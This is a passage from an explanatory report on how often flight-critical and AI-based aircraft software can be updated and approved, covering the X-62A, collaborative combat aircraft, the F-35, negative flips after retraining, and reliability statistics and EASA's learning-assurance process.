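The X-62A is a much harder test of frequent updates, because its experimental software flies the aircraft. It is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), published by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, describes how developers working for the agency uploaded AI agents to the aircraft in December 2022 and made several flights over several days. The agents had learned air combat in simulation. In 2023, they flew against a human-piloted F-16, and DARPA continued those tests in 2024.

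According to Edwards Air Force Base, where the aircraft flies, the team went from first installing the agents to these dogfights in less than a year. Over 21 test flights, the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, an average of about 4,800 per flight. The total does not show how many separate versions flew, and it may count lines rewritten several times more than once. Still, no civil programme could change approved flight-control software nearly this fast.

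An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory credits the aircraft's safety trip system with letting the team fly an agent, update it using the flight data and fly the new version within hours, "without encountering airworthiness or safety issues". If an agent exceeds set limits, the system disconnects it and returns control to a safety pilot, who can also disconnect it at any time. This is a form of runtime assurance, in which a trusted monitor and backup limit what a less trusted program can do. Much of the safety case stays the same when the agents change, because the trip system and the pilots do not change.

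The flights do not show that the agents were reliable. Even if all 21 flights had used a single version and none had failed, the statistical rule applied earlier to airline trials would put the upper limit on the failure rate at about one in seven flights. The agents changed between flights, so the evidence for any one version is even weaker.

The Air Force is adding more sensors to the X-62 VISTA. According to Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*, researchers will be able to compare autonomy software using several sensors in one test environment. This should help them find errors that simulation misses, but the aircraft will remain a test platform.

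### Exchangeable software for uncrewed aircraft

The Air Force is also developing collaborative combat aircraft, which are uncrewed jets that accompany crewed fighters. The first two prototypes are the YFQ-42A from General Atomics and the YFQ-44A from Anduril. Their mission autonomy software determines where they fly and what they do there, while separate flight-control software keeps them stable. For example, the mission software might request a turn to the north, and the flight-control software would then calculate how to move the control surfaces.

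A government-owned standard, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), defines how mission software connects to the aircraft. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* (2026) says the aim is to run any supplier's software on any aircraft that follows the standard. The Air Force reported on 12 February 2026 that flight tests had started with Collins software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI software on the YFQ-44A. But Shield AI said the next day that it expected to start flight tests "in the coming months", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software*.

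ASDNews' *YFQ-44A Flies with Mission Autonomy Software from Anduril & Shield AI* (2026), which reproduces a company statement dated 26 February, describes a YFQ-44A flight that used software from two suppliers. Shield AI's Hivemind completed a set of test manoeuvres, then Anduril's Lattice took over and repeated them.

The flight showed that the aircraft could switch between programs, but not how quickly it could receive a new version. Both were evidently on board before take-off. Engineers had spent several months connecting Hivemind to the flight-control software, using many simulations and tests with real hardware. The standard may have shortened that work, but Anduril gives no comparison with an aircraft that lacks the standard.

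The programme has since moved towards regular service. *U.S. Air Force Awards CCA Production Contracts* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that in June the Air Force awarded contracts for the aircraft and for their mission software, so it can change software suppliers without changing the aircraft. In October, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* (Singsit, 2026) reported that an F-22 had directed a YFQ-44A in flight.

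A YFQ-42A was destroyed when it crashed shortly after take-off in California on 6 April 2026, but nobody was injured. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the crash to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. A standard interface for mission software would not have prevented the crash, because the aircraft depends on the underlying autopilot whichever supplier's mission software it carries.

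The company and the Air Force investigated the crash together, and the company corrected the software. Defense One (2026) reports that flight testing resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash. That is fast for a correction to flight-critical software, but the correction was for an uncrewed prototype returning to testing.

### The F-35

The F-35 is a better test of whether frequent releases can work across a large fleet, since Lockheed Martin has delivered more than 1,100 aircraft to the United States and other countries. In 2018, the programme planned to add functions in small releases about every six months. It later lengthened the intervals and scheduled its three latest versions for the older onboard computers 10 to 13 months apart.

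DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a March 2026 report from the Pentagon's operational test office, compares the plans for those versions with what happened.

| Version | Test iterations planned | Iterations needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions included? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
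| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Not released by September 2025 | No |

Version 30R07 arrived on time only because the programme left out some functions. By the end of September 2025, 30R08 had spent more than 45 months in flight testing. Test teams stopped its operational tests in February 2024 because of critical faults and unstable software, and allowed limited testing again that October. Tests of complete combat missions did not begin until September 2025.

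During fiscal 2025, the teams wrote 17 deficiency reports about 30R08, including six in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions. DOT&E sees this as a sign of inadequate integration and regression testing, the work a good pipeline should do best. If each iteration breaks something that worked before, releasing more of them mainly gives the testers more faults to find.

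The programme also lacks test capacity. Operational testers need eight fully equipped aircraft for most missions, which means equipping twelve to allow for those out of service. Funding and contracting delays have made it difficult to equip that many. A simulator can test combat missions that would be impractical in the air, but the programme does not expect formal accreditation of its model of the 30R08 software until early fiscal 2027, more than three years after the software's planned release. The cybersecurity testers completed only three of their nine planned events in fiscal 2025, partly because they had lost staff.

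Feedback from aircraft in service is also poor. When the F-35's mission systems become unstable, the pilot may have to restart them in flight. The fleet's maintenance system cannot record these restarts automatically, and pilots have often failed to report them, so the reliability figures understate the problem.

A computer upgrade called Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3) has made the delays worse. According to DOT&E, aircraft with the new computers were originally due in 2023, and their first software was meant to provide the same functions as 30R07. *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, says test pilots found that the TR-3 software did not start reliably and that the radar and cockpit displays had problems. Lockheed Martin delivered all 110 of its 2024 aircraft late, by an average of 238 days, and GAO names TR-3 as the main cause.

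The programme began accepting aircraft that were not capable of combat because more than 100 might otherwise have accumulated at the factory. By May 2025, it had accepted 174, which the services could use for training. It withheld about $5 million per aircraft until Lockheed Martin met further conditions. The software on these aircraft was good enough for flight but not for combat, so airworthiness approval cannot have been the main obstacle to combat capability. The programme has also reduced the scope of the wider upgrade, known as Block 4, and expects to complete it in 2031 at the earliest, five years later than first planned.

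GAO's *Actions Needed to Ensure Updated Strategy Improves Persistent Readiness Challenges* (2026) found that the share of time F-35s could perform at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on software delays in new jets, along with scarce parts and corrosion.

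The small-release plan does not explain all these problems, because the new processor also had an immature design, suppliers delivered parts late, and a new sensor system was still in testing. The F-22 programme suggests that a fighter can receive software releases on a regular schedule. DOT&E approved the test plan for the F-22's fourth capability release in January 2025 and observed the tests the following month. The programme is now preparing an overall plan for releases up to the tenth, with detailed test plans each year. The results are classified, so outsiders cannot tell how many defects the releases contained.

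GAO recommends wider use of digital models that developers can test in simulation. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) proposes combining tests that contractors, developers and operational testers now run separately, and building diagnostics into software to find deficiencies earlier. Both proposals would require spending before they saved time. Neither GAO nor DOT&E concludes that the Pentagon should return to slow releases.

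### Whether civil aviation could move as fast

Engineers repeatedly changed flight-critical software on the X-62A without a long approval for each version, and supporters of faster civil releases can cite this as evidence. But the release speeds seem less impressive when compared with how much each program could affect its aircraft.

| Project | Software that changed | What an error could do | Time reported |
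|---|---|---|---|
| Kessel Run | Tanker planning on the ground | Produce a bad plan | About four months for a first version |
| U-2 | Mission software | Mislead analysts | One change during a flight |
| X-62A | AI agents and other flight-critical software | Destroy the aircraft if the protections fail | New agents within hours |
| YFQ-44A | Mission autonomy | Fly the wrong manoeuvre | Several months to connect a second supplier's program |
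| YFQ-42A | Autopilot | Destroy the aircraft | 44 days from crash to next flight |
| F-35, version 30R08 | Mainly combat systems | Fail the mission | More than 45 months in flight testing |

The X-62A flies with a safety pilot who is trained to expect failures and has an ejection seat, so it is closer to a manufacturer's test aircraft than to an airliner in service. Under existing test-flight permits, a civil team with a similar trip system could probably update its test software much more often than most do now, but not the software on airliners in service.

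Some people also object that the military trials involved only a few aircraft. That is true of the X-62A and the prototypes, but it will apply less to uncrewed combat aircraft if the Air Force reaches its target of at least 500, which Trevithick (2026) reports in *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032*. Regular updates to their autopilots would produce much better evidence than 21 flights by one test aircraft.

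Even a fleet that large would not meet the same safety target as airliners. In an invented example, if 500 uncrewed aircraft each flew 200 hours a year and the Air Force accepted one loss per 100,000 hours, it would lose about one aircraft a year. That might be tolerable if they flew over empty land or sea. The civil guideline for a single catastrophic failure condition is 10,000 times stricter, so a record that satisfied the Air Force could provide very little evidence that the aircraft met the civil guideline.

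Separating mission software from flight controls is easier to copy. An airliner's flight management computer resembles mission autonomy in that it chooses a path for the autopilot to fly. A stable interface between the two, with fixed limits, could let a manufacturer correct a fault like the one in the 737 MAX's vertical navigation without changing the autopilot. The correction would still need approval, because a wrong path can lead an aircraft towards a mountain even when the autopilot works correctly. But engineers could reuse more of the existing evidence and concentrate on the paths the new version might choose.

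The F-35 programme's experience suggests that civil manufacturers should expand their testing before they promise more releases. The programme did not have to wait for a civil authority's approval, but it still lacked stable software, suitably equipped aircraft and up-to-date simulators. A civil manufacturer with the same shortages would gain little from faster approval because it would have few finished versions to submit.

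## Why a retrained model is harder to approve than edited code

An AI function is an aircraft function whose behaviour comes from a trained model instead of rules that engineers wrote. Retraining the model can change how the function responds in situations nobody meant to alter, even if the program's code stays the same. Engineers then cannot use most of the methods that let them recheck only part of an ordinary program after an edit. More of the evidence has to come from tests and flying hours, which cannot confirm failure rates as low as the most critical functions require.

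### What retraining changes

Suppose an aircraft has a camera and a model that finds the runway in the picture during an approach. The model is a long calculation with perhaps several million parameters, which are numbers that determine how strongly each feature of the picture affects the answer. Engineers train it on pictures for which they know the right answer. A training program calculates how to change each parameter slightly to reduce the model's errors, changes them all at once, and repeats this many thousands of times. In offline learning, engineers do this on the ground and freeze the parameters before the authority approves the model.

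Pilots then report that the model misses runways covered in snow. Engineers add snowy pictures to the training data and retrain the model. No parameter deals only with snow, so retraining changes nearly all of them. Each one also helps the model recognise runways in the wet, at night and in all other conditions.

A model with only two parameters is enough to show the danger. It multiplies the contrast in the picture by one parameter and the length of the visible runway edges by the other, adds the results, and reports a runway if the total is above 1. Retraining changes the parameters from 1.0 and 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.9. (All these numbers are invented.)

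| Picture | Contrast | Edge length | Score before retraining | Score after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, daylight | 0.2 | 1.3 | 0.85, runway missed | 1.29, runway found |
| Clear night | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.20, runway found | 0.96, runway missed |

The retrained model detects the snowy runway but misses the one at night, even though nobody edited the code or meant to change how it handles night landings.

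### Traces, coverage and impact analysis

In ordinary code, a requirement to detect snow-covered runways would trace to particular lines, and a requirement to detect lit runways at night would trace to others. In a trained model, every requirement about what the model recognises traces to the same file of parameters. Engineers can still record these links, but the links don't help a reviewer find which parameters a requirement depends on, and no one can name the requirement that justifies setting a particular parameter to 0.9.

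Structural coverage fails for a related reason. The program in the example makes one decision, whether the score is above 1. Both before and after retraining, the two pictures make that decision come out true once and false once, which is full coverage. The coverage report is therefore identical for a version that misses the runway at night. A real model is much larger, but its program mostly repeats a few operations, and a handful of pictures may run all of it. A test that compared the program's answer with the correct one would catch the error, but only if somebody had included the night picture.

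Engineers could try to verify the parameters separately, as a DO-178C parameter data item. They could show that the program multiplies and adds correctly for every parameter file in the agreed format, but this would not show that the program can find runways with any particular file.

Change impact analysis, which normally limits how much engineers must verify again, therefore does little to reduce that work for a retrained model. If the new model has the same structure as the old one, it performs the same number of multiplications and uses the same amount of memory, so the evidence about timing and memory should still hold, and partitioning still protects the other programs on the computer. But engineers cannot reuse the evidence that the function gives the right answers.

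EASA lists several of these difficulties in Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning, including how to ensure that models have no "unintended behaviour" and how to cope with the limits of human understanding of them. Its W-shaped process takes part of the evidence from the data and the training.

### New errors behind a better average

Suppose engineers test both versions of the runway model on the same 10,000 pictures, and the number of errors falls from 100 to 80. These totals don't show how many pictures had different results between the two versions.

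| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,850 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

Retraining corrected 70 errors and introduced 50 new ones, which researchers call negative flips. Negative flips make up five-eighths of the retrained model's errors.

The improvement is also less certain than it looks, because the only evidence for it comes from the 120 pictures on which the versions disagree. If both versions were equally good, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 about one time in twelve.

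On an aircraft, a new error can be worse than an old one. The airline may know that the old errors happen on snowy runways and have told its crews not to use the function there, but it has no procedure for errors it has not seen. The new errors may also be concentrated. If 40 of the 50 occur at one airport with unusual lighting, the function will perform much worse there than before.

### What researchers have measured

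*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as new errors divided by all cases, which would be 0.5% for the runway model. *Backward-Compatible Prediction Updates* (2021) reports an earlier finding that one model can get a significant number of cases wrong that another gets right, even when the two differ only in the random numbers used at the start of training. An engineer who compiles the same source code twice with the same tools expects the same program, but can't count on getting the same model by training twice on the same data without controlling every source of randomness.

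An aircraft manufacturer would most often want to update a model by adding new data and training it again. Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues (2023), in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation*, studied this case for classification tasks and found that simple retraining also introduced negative flips.

The most detailed recent figures come from language models. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) compares successive versions of small open models on six tests. The table gives five of the paper's 30 comparisons. MMLU-Pro contains multiple-choice exam questions, and GSM8K contains arithmetic word problems.

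| Update | Test | Change in accuracy, percentage points | Answers the old version got right | Of these, wrong in the new version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | MMLU-Pro | +2.1 | 1,245 | 365 (29%) |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | MMLU-Pro | −0.6 | 951 | 277 (29%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | GSM8K | +3.1 | 1,196 | 31 (3%) |
| Mistral v0.2 to v0.3 | GSM8K | +12.7 | 559 | 132 (24%) |
| Gemma 1.1 to Gemma 2 | GSM8K | +35.6 | 657 | 32 (5%) |

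These percentages are shares of the answers that used to be right, so they are higher than shares of all questions would be. The 365 lost answers are 29% of Qwen2.5's right answers but 12% of the 3,000 questions. Qwen2.5 had answered only 41.5% of the questions correctly, and some of those answers were probably lucky guesses. A new generation of language model also differs from its predecessor far more than a retrained runway model would, so nobody should expect 29% on an aircraft. But the table shows that a manufacturer can't infer the number of new errors from the change in the average score. Mistral gained 12.7 points on GSM8K and lost about a quarter of its right answers, while Gemma gained almost three times as much and lost a twentieth.

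If engineers could predict which cases an update would break, they could concentrate their testing there, much as they do after a change impact analysis. Sheng and Lu tried several signals, including how confident each version was and how far apart the two versions' outputs were. On MMLU-Pro, the old version's confidence predicted breakage fairly well. It was lower for an answer the update broke than for one it did not break 74% to 84% of the time, depending on the update. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. On HumanEval, a programming test, the figure was 44% to 64%, though this range is rough because each update broke only 10 to 17 answers. No signal was best for every task and update.

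A later stage of a system may compensate for an error in the model. *RAGFlip* (2026) measured this for question-answering systems, in which a search program finds passages and a language model answers from them. It replaced an old search program with each of three newer ones and looked at the questions for which the newer one no longer found a relevant passage. Where the final answer had been right before the change, it nearly always became wrong (in 24 of 24, 33 of 35 and 19 of 20 cases). The answer got worse in only 15% to 21% of all the cases examined, but in most of the others it had already been wrong. A manufacturer should therefore count new errors in the complete aircraft function and should not assume that later stages will compensate for them.

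### Ways to reduce new errors

Engineers can change the training by giving more weight to the cases that the old model got right, as in *Positive-Congruent Training*, or by teaching the new model to match the old one's outputs as well as the right answers. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes earlier work that sets a limit, possibly zero, on the negative flip rate. In practice, that work relaxes the limit into a form of training by imitation, which aims for the limit but does not guarantee it. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with adding categories, as when a runway model must also learn to recognise taxiways. New categories tend to shrink the gap between the right answer's score and the next highest score, and the method preserves that gap for the old categories.

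Schumann and colleagues instead use parameter values between those of the old and new models. Halfway between the two versions of the two-parameter model, the parameters are 0.8 and 0.7. The snowy runway then scores 1.07 and the night runway 1.08, so the model finds both. Results with real models will not always be this clear, but Schumann and colleagues found that the method reduced new errors while keeping the new model's better accuracy. It also needs no extra computation when the model runs, which matters on an aircraft with a fixed time limit for computation.

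Letting several newly trained models vote also reduces new errors. *Improving Prediction Backward-Compatiblility in NLP Model Upgrade with Gated Fusion* (2023) found that the benefit soon levels off as the number of models grows. Voting mainly removes errors caused by randomness in training and does little about real differences between the old and new models. The paper's own method, gated fusion, learns how to combine the old and new models' predictions, and it did better than voting. An aircraft using gated fusion would have to store and run both models.

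Sheng and Lu tested a simpler way of using both versions, sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old one. This produced a clear overall gain in only one of three trials (1.8 percentage points), because the old version also answered some questions wrongly that the new one had right.

According to *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024), an update can also make a model less robust in individual cases. The new version may still recognise a runway in the original picture but be fooled by a small, deliberate alteration that did not fool the old version. Counting new errors on ordinary test pictures can miss this loss.

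Even a perfect test result would leave considerable uncertainty about how often a retrained model makes new errors. If a new version made no new errors on 10,000 representative pictures, the 95% upper limit on its rate of new errors would still be 3 in 10,000. For a camera taking ten pictures a second, that limit equals about three new errors every 17 minutes.

### How long a fleet must fly without a failure

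The rule applied earlier to airline trials gives a 95% upper limit of 3/*T* on the hourly failure rate after *T* failure-free hours. It assumes that failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, so the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λ*T*), which is about 5% when λ is 3/*T*.

A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each flying 10 hours a day, accumulates 60,000 flight hours a day. The next table shows how long the fleet would need to fly to support the guideline for each hazard class.

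| Hazard class | Guideline per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 days |
| Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 500 days |
| Catastrophic | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 137 years |

One failure during that time would raise the limit to about 4.7/*T*, and the fleet would need about 217 years to support the last figure.

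Each new version restarts the count of hours unless engineers can justify carrying over some of the old evidence. With monthly updates, no version would collect more than about 1.8 million hours, enough to support a rate of 1 in 600,000. Even with yearly updates, each version would collect only about 22 million hours, too few for the hazardous class. With online learning, where a model keeps changing its own parameters in service, every change would restart the count.

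The calculation also assumes that the flight hours are independent and representative, and that somebody would notice every failure. These assumptions are harder to meet for an AI function. Flying in summer reveals little about how the function performs in snow, and a hundred aircraft landing at one airport in the same fog are closer to one trial than to a hundred. A runway model can also make an error that has no consequences because the pilot is looking out of the window, and that error may never be recorded.

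Authorities rely on development evidence, rather than this test, to approve ordinary aircraft software. After an edit, engineers can show that most of that evidence is still valid. Retraining a model weakens its development evidence, and the statistics cannot compensate for that loss.

### Two warnings from 1993

Two papers published in 1993 showed how wide this gap is. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. It would run for 10 billion hours on average before failing. If engineers ran 10,000 copies day and night, they would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. (This requirement is ten times stricter than one failure per billion hours, and the 114 years is an average wait, so the figure is not comparable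 with the 137 years above.)

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined reliability growth models, which use the record of past failures and corrections to predict how reliable a program has become as engineers keep improving it. In one experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first correction to 0.0008 after the sixth. By extending the trend, they found that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and that finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

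Computing power has weakened part of this argument. Splitting the work across 10,000 computers would cut 340,000 years to 34, and a larger data centre could cut it further. But the calculation holds only if the trend continues far beyond the data and the simulated inputs match real ones. For a camera-based function, engineers would have to show that billions of artificial pictures contain the rare combinations of light, weather and dirt that cause failures in flight.

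In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) used Bayesian statistics, which revise a prior belief as evidence arrives. They showed that an observer who starts with no useful knowledge should give a program that has run for *t* hours without failing an even chance of running for another *t* hours without failing. This observer must therefore see a billion hours without failure before giving even odds of a billion more. Claiming more than this requires a strong prior belief, which also needs evidence to support it.

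They also described diminishing returns from testing and fixing faults. In one command-and-control system, the average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time, a little under fourfold, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. Frequent faults show up early, and the rare ones that remain take longer and longer to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

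Most reliability growth models assume that a correction removes a fault and adds none. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad correction can reduce reliability by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a correction seems to be to run the program for a long time afterwards. For some large programs, corrections eventually became as likely to do harm as good. The warning applies directly to retraining. An engineer correcting code can at least inspect the few lines that changed, whereas each retraining changes nearly all the model's parameters.

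A pipeline's record of good releases is not enough for authorities to trust the next one. If all *n* releases so far have succeeded and nothing else is known, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After 20 good releases, that is 21 in 22. Reaching 99.9% would take 998 releases. The formula also assumes that the releases are alike and that somebody can tell whether each one succeeded, but nobody can tell whether a release meets a limit of one in a billion.

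Littlewood and Strigini therefore suggest designing systems so that safety does not depend on such extreme software reliability. They cite British nuclear guidance under which safety software was never assumed to fail less often than once in 10,000 demands.

### Carrying evidence from one version to the next

Some standards do not count the old version's record as evidence for the new one. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) notes that the industrial safety standard IEC 61508 accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. Discarding the record completely seems wasteful if, for example, 6,000 aircraft have flown with a model for a year and the new version differs only slightly.

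Since 2020, a group of researchers mostly based in Britain has used conservative Bayesian inference to look for a defensible middle course. An assessor states only a few beliefs that evidence can support, and the method gives the worst result across all priors consistent with them. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) applies it to the chance that a program will handle a given number of future demands without failing.

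*On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) applies the method to a new system that is probably no worse than the old one. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails less than once in 1,000 demands and 90% sure that the new one is no worse. Before any tests of the new system, the worst-case chance of failure on the next demand is 11%. After 1,000 demands without a failure, it is 0.104%. It cannot fall below 0.1%, the limit assumed for the old system, however many tests the new one passes.

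The result improves greatly if the assessor can also claim some chance that the old system is perfect. With a 50% chance of perfection, 10,000 failure-free demands bring the worst case down to about 1 in 27,000. A claim of possible perfection may be reasonable for a very simple shutdown program, but it is hard to make for a model that made 100 errors on 10,000 test pictures, unless the rest of the system reliably catches such errors.

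Littlewood and colleagues also warn against using the old system's estimated reliability as the prior for a better new one, although doing so looks cautious. Suppose the old system is equally likely to fail once in 10,000 demands or once in two. In the first case the new system is just as reliable, and in the second it fails only once in 100 demands. After 100 demands without a failure, an assessor using the old system's prior rules out the rate of one in two and concludes that the new system fails once in 10,000 demands. But a failure rate of one in 100 is harder to detect than one in two, because a system with that rate survives 100 demands more than a third of the time. The correct estimate is about one failure in 360 demands, which is 28 times the assessor's estimate.

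The belief that a new version is no worse also needs evidence. Salako and colleagues describe changes that could support it, such as removing a known defect or adding an independent safety monitor. They suggest basing confidence on how often similar changes have made things worse. A manufacturer could keep such a record for retraining, but it would have to track dangerous failures, which may have little effect on average accuracy. Average accuracy fell in only one of Sheng and Lu's 30 comparisons, but that does not justify about 97% confidence that a retrained model is no more dangerous. A version with 20 fewer errors overall could still make more of the errors that lead an aircraft away from the runway.

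Old evidence can also stop helping. Salako and colleagues calculate how many failure-free miles a driverless car needs before an assessor can be 95% confident that it causes a fatal event less than once in 100 million miles. If the assessor starts out 90% confident that the car met a much stricter design goal, a car with no earlier experience needs about 75 million miles. With enough good evidence from earlier operation in another city, the number of new miles can fall to zero, but it starts to rise again beyond roughly 500 million earlier miles. A very long record makes the earlier operation look almost perfect, but under the assessor's stated beliefs, the new operation could still be much less safe. The assessor would need further evidence linking the two operations to rule that out.

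Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, illustrate how much evidence from one setting can replace evidence from another. In their example, a driverless car that has operated in winter now has to operate in summer. Its 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones, and the benefit levels off as the winter record grows. They want to support only a modest claim, fewer than one failure in 1,000 scenarios. They also keep the car's software fixed and leave updates to future work, but a retrained model could differ from its predecessor in less predictable ways than summer differs from winter.

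All these calculations treat failures on separate demands as independent. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) extends conservative inference to cases where they may not be. This matters for a camera that captures almost the same picture many times in a row.

The records must also distinguish between types of failure. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) examines a driverless car's safety monitor that can either miss a danger or intervene unnecessarily. If the log records only that the monitor failed, not how, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to use the data cautiously. An airline that hopes to reuse evidence from one version of a runway model for the next would therefore have to record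 whether each failure was a missed runway or a false detection, along with the software version and the conditions at the time.

Salako and Muhammad also describe "confidence bootstrapping", a proposal by Bishop and colleagues to start with limited use and expand it as the record of safe operation grows. This keeps the expected number of accidents low while the evidence is weak, because few vehicles are in use. For an airline, it would limit the total risk to the fleet but not the risk to passengers on the first aircraft.

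## The steps from in-service data to an updated AI function

Data from airline flights can show where a trained model performs badly and can be used to develop a better one. EASA has published a process for developing such models, and researchers have proposed ways to extend it into a loop that runs from flight records to an approved update. The proposals fit together fairly well in theory, but the publications report no complete update of an approved aircraft function.

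### EASA's W-shaped process

Aircraft engineers usually draw development as a V. The left side goes down from the requirements for the whole aircraft to those for each part, and the right side goes back up through the tests that match each level. The V leaves out the data that gives a trained model its behaviour, so in 2021 EASA proposed a W-shaped process for the trained part of a system. EASA's *MLEAP Final Report*, from a research project on approving machine learning, shows the W overlapping the V that engineers still follow for everything else.

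The W-shaped process provides learning assurance. Learning assurance is all the work done to show, with enough confidence, that engineers have found and corrected the errors in the learning process so that the model performs as required.

| Step | What engineers do | Example for a runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Set requirements for the data and the model | Outline the runway in time on at least 97% of approaches |
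| Data management | Collect, label, check and divide the data | Reserve some airports for testing |
| Learning process management | Choose the type of model and the training settings | Decide how heavily to penalise a missed runway |
| Training | Train the model | Produce a file of parameters |
| Learning process verification | Test the model on data it has not seen | Count misses at the reserved airports |
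| Implementation | Convert the model for the aircraft's computer | Round the parameters to save memory |
| Verification of the converted model | Repeat the tests on that computer | Check whether rounding caused new misses |
| Independent verification of data and learning | Check the earlier steps again | Have a second team look for wrong labels |
| Requirements verification | Show that the trained part meets its requirements | Confirm the 97% |

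The middle peak of the W comes after the fifth step, when the model has passed its tests on the developers' computers but does not yet run on the aircraft's computers. If a test fails, engineers can go back to the data or the training settings. Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper, published in 2024, applies the process mainly to supervised learning, in which every training example is labelled with the right answer. In June, EASA (2026) released for comment a proposed Issue 03 that adds reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and AI based on explicit rules and knowledge.

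### Objectives that engineers may be unable to verify

Some of EASA's objectives are hard to meet even for simple models. *On the Feasibility of EASA Learning Assurance Objectives for Machine Learning Components* (de Grancey and colleagues, 2024) examines them for a neural network that reproduces a standard model of the Earth's magnetic field, and finds ambiguous definitions, prohibitive computing requirements and very limited theoretical guarantees. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (Christensen and colleagues, 2025), from the German Aerospace Center, accepts the general process but notes that engineers can verify some objectives only by experiment and cannot verify others at all.

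One difficult objective concerns generalisation, which is how well a model performs on new data. EASA suggests estimating how much worse the model might perform in service than on known data, and adding the difference as a safety margin. Engineers can base the estimate on tests or on the model's complexity.

Suppose the developers test the model on *n* independent pictures and accept a 5% chance that their upper limit on its error rate is wrong. By a standard formula, the true error rate is then at most √(ln 20 / (2*n*)) above the measured rate. For 10,000 pictures, this margin is 1.2 percentage points, so if the measured rate is 1%, they can claim a true rate of at most 2.2%.

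The complexity approach starts from the error rate on the training data, so its margin has to cover every model that training could have produced. In the simplest version, with *M* possible models and *n* training pictures, the margin is √((ln *M* + ln 20) / (2*n*)). A model with a million parameters of 32 bits each has 2^(32 million) possible versions. With 10,000 training pictures, the margin is then about 3,300 percentage points, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 100%. Tighter formulas exist, but it remains difficult to get a useful margin for large networks.

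EASA acknowledges that even the useful margin of 1.2 points applies only to the average over all conditions. The margin does not limit the error rate at any one airport.

### Adding operations to the W

The W ends when the trained part has passed its tests. Christensen and colleagues compare it with DevOps, in which the people who develop software and the people who run it share one continuous loop. The W has counterparts to the DevOps steps of planning, coding, building and testing, although much of the "coding" is preparing data and setting up the training. It has no counterparts to the other four steps, which are releasing, deploying, operating and monitoring.

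The German framework adds these four steps after the W and returns the findings to the next round of development. It also starts earlier, with a concept of operations, which is a description of the system that all its users and developers agree on. From this, engineers derive the operational domain, which in EASA's usage covers the conditions for the whole system, and then the operational design domain, which covers only the trained part. (The car industry uses "operational design domain" for the whole system, so the phrase can mean different things in different papers.) Each of these documents has a matching test at the end.

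The two domains can differ in size. If a runway detector is meant for runways at least 30 metres wide, engineers might start the design domain of its trained part at 25 metres, because training on slightly narrower runways can improve results near the 30-metre limit.

Christensen and colleagues suggest a fast cycle inside the company, where each version runs in a simulator, and a slower one in which mature versions go through certification and then onto aircraft. They do not expect airliners to receive a new model every week. Only software with no safety effect, such as an AI function that recommends films to passengers, could update itself over a wireless link. They also argue that continuous development can overcome the opacity of trained models, which seems too hopeful. Repeated updates can reveal more about where a model fails, but retraining does not make its parameters easier to understand.

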